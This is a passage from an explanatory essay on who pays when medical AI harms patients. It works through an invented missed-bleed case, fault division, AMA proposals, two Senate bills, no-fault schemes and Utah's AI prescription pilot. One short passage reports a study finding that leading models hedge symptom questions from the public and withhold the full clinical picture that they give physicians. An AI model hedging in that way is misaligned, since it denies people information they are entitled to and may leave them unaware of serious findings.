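Mello and Guha also advise hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely. They measure risk by the likelihood of errors, the chance that someone will catch them, the harm if nobody does, and the likelihood that an injured patient would win compensation. Considering the last factor makes sense for a hospital's budget but not for its patients. Lawyers seldom find older people's claims worth taking, so a hospital that gave this factor much weight would monitor the tools used on older patients less closely.

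By 2026 hospitals seemed to have less bargaining power, at least with the companies that build the most advanced general models. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and these companies over who will control AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said that in most states the provider is currently liable when something goes wrong, but that Utah was considering shared liability. He also pointed to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance.

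Anderson named no hospitals and described no contract terms, so it is hard to tell how many deals the disagreement has delayed. But his account fits the market, where hospitals can choose among many bleed detectors but only a few companies offer the most capable general models. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association, in an issue brief, assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations.

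### A hospital that ignored the warnings

In the second version of the invented case, the software and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Suppose the hospital required its radiologists to use the software, and eight months earlier two of them had reported small bleeds that it missed. The hospital's AI committee recorded the reports but took no further action and told nobody else.

If the radiologist was careless, the hospital is probably liable even if the radiologist was a contractor, because the patient came in as an emergency. If the bleed was so faint that a careful radiologist could have missed it, the vicarious claim fails, but the corporate negligence claim does not depend on the radiologist's carelessness. The committee's record shows that the hospital knew of the defect, and an expert could testify that a competent hospital would have warned its radiologists or suspended the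 tool.

Causation is harder to prove, because the hospital can argue, as the developer can, that the radiologist had to read every image anyway. The patient can again cite the study of NHS breast-screening readers. On its figures, about half of the cancers that the typical reader missed with the software would have been found without it. The hospital would dispute how far that finding applies to brain scans.

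The lawyer can calculate how much the committee's record is worth. The damages, the lawyer's fee and expenses, and the 60 per cent chance that a correct report would have prevented the harm are the same as before. Suppose the jury has a 25 per cent chance of finding the radiologist careless. If it does not, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding the hospital negligent and a 50 per cent chance of accepting that the hospital's failure led to the missed bleed.

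| Claim (illustrative) | Chance of winning | Lawyer's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's negligence only | 15% | $35,000 loss |
| Radiologist's negligence and corporate negligence | 31% | $33,000 gain |

An English patient whose radiologist worked for the trust would need the second claim only if the radiologist was not negligent. The trust might then call experts to testify that other responsible hospitals also kept using the tool. Under *Bolitho*, the trust would still need a logical reason for not passing on the two reports of missed bleeds it had recorded to the people who relied on the tool.

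If the hospital had an indemnity for output errors, it would try to recover the award from the developer. The developer would reply that the hospital misused the tool by continuing to require it despite knowing that it missed small bleeds.

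## Dividing the loss among clinician, hospital and developer

The patient in the invented case can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer in the same lawsuit. Suppose the damages are $1,000,000 and the jury assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the radiologist, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the developer. How much each defendant pays, and how much the patient receives, depends on the state's rules, the contracts between the defendants, and which defendants have money or insurance.

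### When one defendant does not pay

If all three can pay, the radiologist owes $500,000, the hospital $300,000 and the developer $200,000. A hospital that employs the radiologist is also vicariously liable for the radiologist's share, so it could end up paying $800,000.

The patient may be unable to sue the developer, for example because its device had premarket approval. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient would then receive $800,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from the clinician and hospital, who would normally divide the developer's $200,000 share in proportion to their own fault, five to three.

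| Situation | Radiologist pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay their shares | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer cannot be sued, several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Developer cannot be sued, joint and several liability | $625,000 | $375,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital has indemnified the developer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
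| Everyone followed accepted practice | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the hospital is solvent, an indemnity clause changes who pays but not how much compensation the patient receives. A patient with the same injury bears the whole loss if everyone followed accepted practice and the software had no defect.

Most American states have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s, often by applying it only to defendants with a large share of the fault. In Texas, a defendant has to be more than 50 per cent responsible, so one percentage point in a jury's rough estimate can make a difference of several hundred thousand dollars. At exactly 50 per cent, the radiologist would owe $500,000, but at 51 per cent the patient could collect the whole $1,000,000 from the radiologist alone. In Iowa, 50 per cent is enough, but only for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. British and German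 courts generally hold every wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and let whoever pays recover contributions from the rest.

How much the patient recovers in damages also depends on whether jurors may assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case. If they may, the radiologist and the hospital will argue that the absent developer was mostly responsible, and under several liability the patient loses whatever share the jury assigns to the developer. Otherwise, the jury divides all the fault between the radiologist and the hospital, and the patient recovers the full amount.

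A settlement with one defendant can change what the others owe. Suppose the developer settles early for $50,000, and a jury later sets the loss at $1 million and assigns the developer 20% of the fault. Some states subtract the settlement from the award, so the clinician and hospital still owe $950,000. Others subtract the developer's share of the fault, so the clinician and hospital owe $800,000 and the patient receives $850,000 in total. In those states, a patient's lawyer who accepts a small settlement from the developer risks a lower total recovery if the jury assigns the developer a large share of the fault.

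### Keeping the clinician responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, took the most traditional position in guidance it adopted in April 2024. Under the guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations, and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected one. The guidance concerns professional conduct and does not change malpractice law, but most courts today would probably approach a claim the same way.

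The argument for leaving the loss with the doctor is that the doctor sees the patient and has the last chance to stop an error. If the loss moved to a software company, doctors might check its output less carefully. Economic theory offers some support. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) finds that making the physician alone fully liable leads to socially efficient care. However, it finds the same for a rule that combines strict liability for AI producers with fault-based liability for users. Because both rules are efficient in the model, a legislature has to choose between them on practical grounds, such as who can pay.

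Mao, Huang and Shen, in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, model a doctor who chooses among standard treatment, their own judgement and an imperfect AI recommendation. They find that a uniform level of liability for every doctor who departs from standard care often works as well as a rule tailored to each doctor's skill, particularly if standard care is reliable or the AI is highly accurate. Under a uniform rule, courts would not have to decide whether a particular doctor was good enough to overrule the AI. Doctors would also keep their existing incentive to ignore the AI's unusual recommendations, a drawback that Mao, Huang and Shen evidently think is often acceptable.

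Negligence law already takes account of control, so a radiologist who read the scan carefully owes no damages, however bad the software was. This responds to the objection that radiologists cannot inspect the training data or change the threshold. Vaidya reports the American Medical Association's version of that objection, which is that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control.

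That reply works for assistive tools but not for autonomous ones, because with those the doctor has made no reading that a court could call careful or careless. Another weakness is that American doctors commonly carry about $1 million of insurance per claim, which would compensate the hypothetical patient but would not pay for 50 years of care for a brain-damaged child.

### What the American Medical Association wants

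Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA published a framework on October 29, 2026, on how different parties should bear responsibility for failures of clinical AI. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework singles out the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. In the invented case, such a clause costs the hospital $200,000. According to Tanner, the AMA's principle is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

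Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to check.

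The AMA now asks for protection from liability that already exists, which is a change from its earlier position. In its November 2024 *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA strongly opposed new liability for physicians, particularly under a federal rule that requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by algorithms.

Critics can fairly say that the AMA wants doctors to keep control without bearing the consequences. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (August 2026) reported on another AMA framework, in which the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care and that AI can't replace them. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports that the association also adopted a policy at its November meeting that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. One speaker on an AMA panel, quoted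 by Medical Economics, told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". If doctors are indispensable because their judgement catches the software's mistakes, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for that judgement.

The AMA could reply that controlling a patient's treatment is different from controlling a model's design, and that it only wants each party to answer for its own part. That is a good answer if the software gave the doctor false information that nobody at the bedside could have checked, but not for the missed bleed, because the radiologist had the images.

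In court, the parties would dispute the meaning of "as intended". A radiologist who skimmed the scan because the software found nothing should not qualify for the shield, since tools like BriefCase leave the clinician to view the full images. A radiologist who looked at every image and carelessly missed the bleed would argue that they followed the instructions. If a court agreed, the shield would excuse an ordinary mistake unrelated to AI.

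If the proposed shield removed the radiologist's $500,000 share, the patient would get only the remaining $500,000 under several liability, unless the law moved the radiologist's share to someone else. The AMA argues that manufacturers, vendors and possibly health systems should be responsible instead, but an American patient still has to prove that the software was defective or the hospital careless. Compulsory insurance doesn't remove that burden, because it only ensures that a liable company can pay.

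Other groups also propose rules that would suit their own members. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that are not based on a product's actual risk.

### Making one organisation pay

Enterprise liability would make the hospital legally responsible for its contractors and software as well as its own staff. The patient would then have one solvent defendant and would not need to work out which of three parties had been careless. The hospital is also well placed to prevent errors because it selects the software, sets some of its thresholds, trains the staff and keeps the logs.

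The drawback of enterprise liability is that a small rural hospital knows little more than the radiologist about how the model works, and might avoid AI altogether if it had to pay for every failure. Supporters would answer that hospitals can use contracts to pass the cost on to developers, but hospitals seem to lack the bargaining power to do this with the companies that build the most capable general models. Enterprise liability also doesn't solve the accepted-practice problem, because the hospital is still liable only if someone there was negligent.

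For autonomous tools, strict liability for the developer seems more appropriate. No clinician examines the patient's image, and the developer has the test data, can correct the fault for every customer at once and can spread the cost through its price. The European Union's new directive already comes close to this by making manufacturers strictly liable for defects in software.

A stricter version, in which the developer pays for every harmful miss, could make the developer pay more than human readers who miss more people. Suppose an autonomous tool screens 10,000 people for diabetic eye disease, finds 87 per cent of the 1,000 who have it and misses 130. Of the people it misses, 1 per cent suffer an avoidable injury valued at $200,000. Human readers would miss 200 people, with the same rate and value of injury, but only one in ten of their misses would be negligent.

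| For 10,000 people screened (illustrative) | Autonomous tool | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 130 | 200 |
| Total harm to patients | $260,000 | $400,000 |
| Harm the reader or developer must pay for | $260,000 | $40,000 |
| Liability cost per person screened | $26 | $4 |

The tool does a third less harm than human readers, but its liability costs are more than six times as high. A clinic comparing prices might keep the human readers, and more patients would lose their sight. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the $26 is a real cost, which patients would otherwise bear, and that the distortion comes from leaving human misses uncompensated. They are right about the source of the distortion, but a legislature that changed only the rule for software would still push clinics towards the less accurate reader. Requiring developers to pay only for defects, as the EU does,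 reduces the problem because a tool that performs as well as patients are entitled to expect is not defective.

### Two bills in the United States Senate

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors that arise when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product. In return, the developer would have to publish the main instructions that govern the system's behaviour and a model card describing its data, uses and performance. The developer would have to keep these documents up to date and tell professionals about known weaknesses. The protection would not cover fraud, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

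The bill's safe harbour is attractive because doctors would get information they now lack. A radiologist who knows that half of a tool's flags are false can decide sensibly how to treat them. The objection is that disclosure doesn't make a tool any safer for a patient who never sees the documents. In the hypothetical case, a developer that had published them would not be liable, and the patient would receive $800,000 under several liability. If neither the radiologist nor the hospital had been careless, the patient would receive nothing, even with proof of a serious design defect. The bill's supporters can reply that the professional remains answerable and may refuse a poorly documented tool, but doctors in hospitals with compulsory tools complain that they don't have that choice.

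The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Injured people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, could sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failures. The bill would also restrict contract terms that take away users' rights. A company that deploys an AI system could be liable as its developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

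The bill would settle whether software is a product, a question on which American courts still disagree. In the earlier estimate, an American patient had a 7 per cent chance of winning against the developer of the tool that missed the bleed. Requiring the court to treat the software as a product would raise that chance only to about 10 per cent, because the patient would still have to prove the defect and its effect on the radiologist. The bill might matter more for devices with premarket approval, because the federal statute that blocks claims against their makers applies to state requirements, and a claim under the AI LEAD Act would be federal.

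Developers object that a new federal claim on top of state law would raise their costs and discourage small companies. Supporters answer that makers of cars and drugs have faced product liability for decades. Both bills went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, which looks unlikely.

### Paying without proof of fault

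New Zealand replaced most injury lawsuits with a public insurance scheme in 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment, 80 per cent of lost earnings up to a limit, and a lump sum, small by American standards, for permanent impairment. In exchange, people cannot sue for compensatory damages over an injury the scheme covers. Since 2005, patients claiming for a treatment injury have had to show that treatment caused the injury and that it was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. They do not have to show that anyone was careless.

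In *Health Affairs* in 2006, Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson put the scheme's administrative costs at about 10 per cent of spending, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for malpractice systems elsewhere. The law gives the corporation at most nine months to decide even a complicated claim, while American claims in the closed-claims study were resolved an average of five years after the injury.

New Zealand's record gives little support to opponents' fear that doctors and hospitals will take less care if nobody can sue them, but it also gives little evidence that the scheme makes care safer. A review of records from 1998 found adverse events in 12.9 per cent of hospital admissions, against 10.8 per cent in a British study of about the same period. Such studies count injuries differently, so a gap of that size proves little. New Zealand patients can also complain to a Health and Disability Commissioner,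 who investigates poor care separately from compensation. Research by Bismark and colleagues found that elderly, Māori, Pacific and poorer patients were less likely to claim compensation, much as older and poorer Americans are less likely to sue.

Cost is a more serious objection for the United States. In the Harvard study, negligence accounted for 27 per cent of injuries from treatment, so a scheme that covered all of them would make nearly four times as many patients eligible. Lower payments and legal costs would offset some of the added expense, but how much would depend on how many people filed claims.

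The drug made the stroke patient's undetected bleed worse, and under New Zealand's no-fault scheme the patient would probably receive some compensation without proving that the radiologist, the hospital or the software company had done anything wrong. But the scheme would leave out some patients injured by accepted practice. A woman who lost her chest muscles in a radical mastectomy would not be covered, because the loss was a necessary part of the operation. The headache patient would probably not be covered either. In *Adlam* (2017), New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that a "failure" to give treatment occurs only if the patient should have had it at the time, judged without hindsight. Claims over a failure to treat therefore still depend on the accepted standard of care, even though the scheme was meant to do without fault.

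Denmark's scheme goes somewhat further and pays if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. In some cases it also pays if an equally good alternative treatment would have avoided the injury, even if this is clear only in hindsight. An American legislature could also limit a no-fault scheme to AI tools and charge their makers. The federal vaccine injury programme works this way, with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

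### Why the best rule depends on the medical record

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) explains why no single liability rule is best in every case. Its model concerns AI that acts as a doctor instead of advising one. The model centers on the medical record that a court, insurer or regulator can use, including inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes.

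In a hypothetical case, an AI system sets doses of a drug that prevents strokes, and 100 of its patients have strokes, each costing $100,000. Wrong doses caused 20 of the strokes, 30 occurred in patients who had skipped their tablets, and the other 50 would have happened anyway.

If the record separates these causes, the law can make the company pay for its 20 errors, a total of $2 million. The company then saves $100,000 for each error it prevents, which gives it exactly the right incentive to take care. Chan calls this the standard ideal of accident law.

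If the record shows only that a patient under the AI's care had a stroke, a court has to use a cruder rule.

| Rule (illustrative) | Company pays in total | Company saves by preventing one error |
|---|---|---|
| Record separates the causes, company pays for its errors | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Record does not, company pays for every stroke | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Record does not, company pays 20% of every stroke | $2 million | $20,000 |

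Making the company pay for every stroke keeps it careful, but it then pays five times the losses its errors caused and compensates patients who skipped their tablets. Chan argues that the payment that deters errors by the AI also insures patients against their own hidden behaviour. If the company pays a fifth of each loss, the total matches the losses its errors caused, but the company has only a fifth of the incentive to prevent them.

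The worry that compensation would encourage patients to take risks seems exaggerated for injuries like strokes, since few people would risk one for the money. It is more plausible for smaller losses, such as a rash or a wasted course of treatment. An excessive compensation bill is a problem in either case, because it could drive a useful system off the market.

Two causes can also combine. Suppose the risk of a stroke is 1 per cent with the right dose taken properly, 2 per cent if only the dose is wrong, 2 per cent if the patient only skips tablets, and 10 per cent if both happen. When both happen, the right dose would have cut the risk from 10 per cent to 2, and so would taking the tablets properly. The company and the patient therefore each controlled eight of the ten points, and their scores of 80 per cent add up to 160 per cent. A jury that divided the blame equally would charge the company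 for only five of the eight points it controlled, which is too little to make it take proper care. Chan therefore scores each party's marginal responsibility instead of asking which cause was probably responsible. The same difficulty affects the division of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the missed bleed, where each defendant might have prevented the whole injury.

Chan finds that the best liability rule depends on what the record can show. It may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, comparative fault or a warranty whose payments vary continuously. He treats insurance, enterprise liability, no-fault compensation and regulation as ways to change the record, the party who is liable or the source of the money. Nobody has measured how well real medical records distinguish the causes of harm, so the model is more useful for criticising a proposal than for choosing one.

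Developers design the record as well as the recommendations. A company could make its system add "see a doctor within 24 hours" to every answer, so that almost any bad outcome looked like the patient's failure to follow advice. Something similar may already be happening. *Defensive AI* (2026) reports that most leading models hedge when a member of the public asks about symptoms but give a physician the full clinical picture. It argues that companies that hedge to avoid claims over bad advice may face claims for withholding a life-threatening finding.

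A legislature could respond by specifying which records must be kept. For the missed bleed, these would be the original scan, the software version, its threshold, its output and the time when the radiologist opened that output. These records cost little to store, and without them the patient can prove almost nothing about the software.

### An AI company with malpractice insurance

Utah has the closest thing to a real-world test of a developer taking responsibility for medical decisions. In January 2026, Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there through a chatbot, under an arrangement that lets state officials waive certain rules for promising AI. According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal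 to a pharmacy or refer the patient to a doctor. The 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since they were prescribed.

According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before Doctronic's AI handles them alone, and a random 10 per cent sample after that. The company reports that the AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time, and it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The match rate is for routine renewals and does not show how well the AI does harder work. In the company's own study of 500 telehealth consultations, the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80 per cent of the time.

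Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers an April 20 letter from 11 of the board's 14 members. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the pilot halted and the state refused. Officials have since removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The problems reported so far look minor. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the company's own case analyses, as reported on the state's website, rated incidents from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", though doctors were still overseeing the programme at the time.

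Utah has waived some licensing rules but not patients' rights to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves every legal remedy against the company. It also requires Doctronic to indemnify the state agencies and report patient harm. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies in such pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and, before enrolling any patients, must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes the AI.

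Each renewal also goes out under the licence of a doctor the company employs, so an injured patient can sue that doctor for ordinary malpractice. The doctor may never have looked at the case. Courts have not decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that this is "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

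The pilot also illustrates Chan's point about records. If the chatbot renews a blood thinner for a patient with a new ulcer, the court will want to know whether the ulcer was in the notes or the patient failed to mention it. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's slides list better record access and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

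Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that Utah's experiment also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Nolla's system may diagnose and treat mild acne, so it makes decisions that no doctor has already made. Doctronic's original term ran until October 2026, and the state can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

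### What insurers will not cover

An insurer can estimate next year's claims against doctors from decades of past ones, but it has no such history for an AI system. Saag, a practising doctor, asks in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* how anyone underwrites an algorithm, given that no clinician is right every time. The bigger difficulty is that an algorithm's errors occur together. Rare mistakes by 1,000 different doctors produce claims at a steady rate, but if one faulty update makes a system overlook ulcers, hundreds of patients on blood thinners may bleed in the same month. A policy that paid up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year would cover only three patients with losses like the one in the invented case.

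Some insurers have reacted by excluding AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions.

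These exclusions are mainly for business policies, not doctors' malpractice cover, which normally pays for careless treatment whether or not the doctor used software. But they could leave a hospital or a small developer without cover. A generative AI exclusion probably wouldn't apply to a conventional bleed detector, while an absolute exclusion would. Many professional liability policies also exclude liability the insured has taken on by contract, so the hospital that indemnified the developer might have to pay the extra $200,000 itself.

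### Comparing the rules

The table applies each rule to the missed bleed, with the same division of fault and several liability.

| Rule | Patient receives | Who pays | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone is responsible | $1,000,000, if insurance covers it | Radiologist | Doctors avoid unfamiliar tools |
| AMA shield, if it applies | $500,000, or more if the law moves the radiologist's share | Hospital and developer | Doctors use AI more readily, developers charge more |
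| Hospital enterprise liability | $1,000,000 | Hospital | Large hospitals adopt, small ones may wait |
| Strict developer liability | $1,000,000, but only if the tool had been autonomous | Developer | Prices rise |
| RISE Act | $800,000 | Radiologist and hospital | Developers benefit, doctors become warier |
| AI LEAD Act | $1,000,000 | All three | Some small developers may leave |
| No-fault scheme | Less, but without proof of fault | Public fund or a levy | Little change |

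Predictions about how liability affects adoption are guesses, and less liability may not always mean more use of AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor who can be liable if an algorithm serves a disadvantaged group badly. As liability rises, the doctor at first uses AI less for those patients. Beyond a certain point, the doctor's liability leads the developer to invest in making the algorithm more accurate for these patients, and the doctor uses it more. A law requiring equal accuracy for disadvantaged and other patients could hurt both groups by distorting the developer's investment. Uncertainty about liability has not stopped doctors from using AI. The urgent care journal JUCM cites an AMA survey in which 81 per cent of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, about double the 2023 level, though this includes paperwork.

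With an assistive tool, the radiologist can catch a particular miss, the hospital can see a pattern of misses, and only the developer can correct the model. Dividing the loss by fault gives each of them a reason to prevent errors. A rule that exempts one of the three, as the AMA shield and the RISE Act would, weakens that party's reason to do so. Joint and several liability protects the patient if one of them cannot pay.

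The case for placing the loss on the developer is much clearer when the tool is autonomous, because the developer can prevent the error and has nearly all the information. It may lack the money to pay, so compulsory insurance of the kind Utah requires matters more here than the exact legal test. The developer should be liable when the tool performs worse than promised or worse than a competent clinician would, since holding it liable for every miss would favour less accurate human readers.

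None of the fault-based rules compensates a patient who was injured despite careful, conventional care. Strict product liability covers a few such patients, if the software was defective. A no-fault scheme could cover more, but only if the legislature chose, as Denmark's did, to pay for some injuries that could have been avoided only with hindsight.
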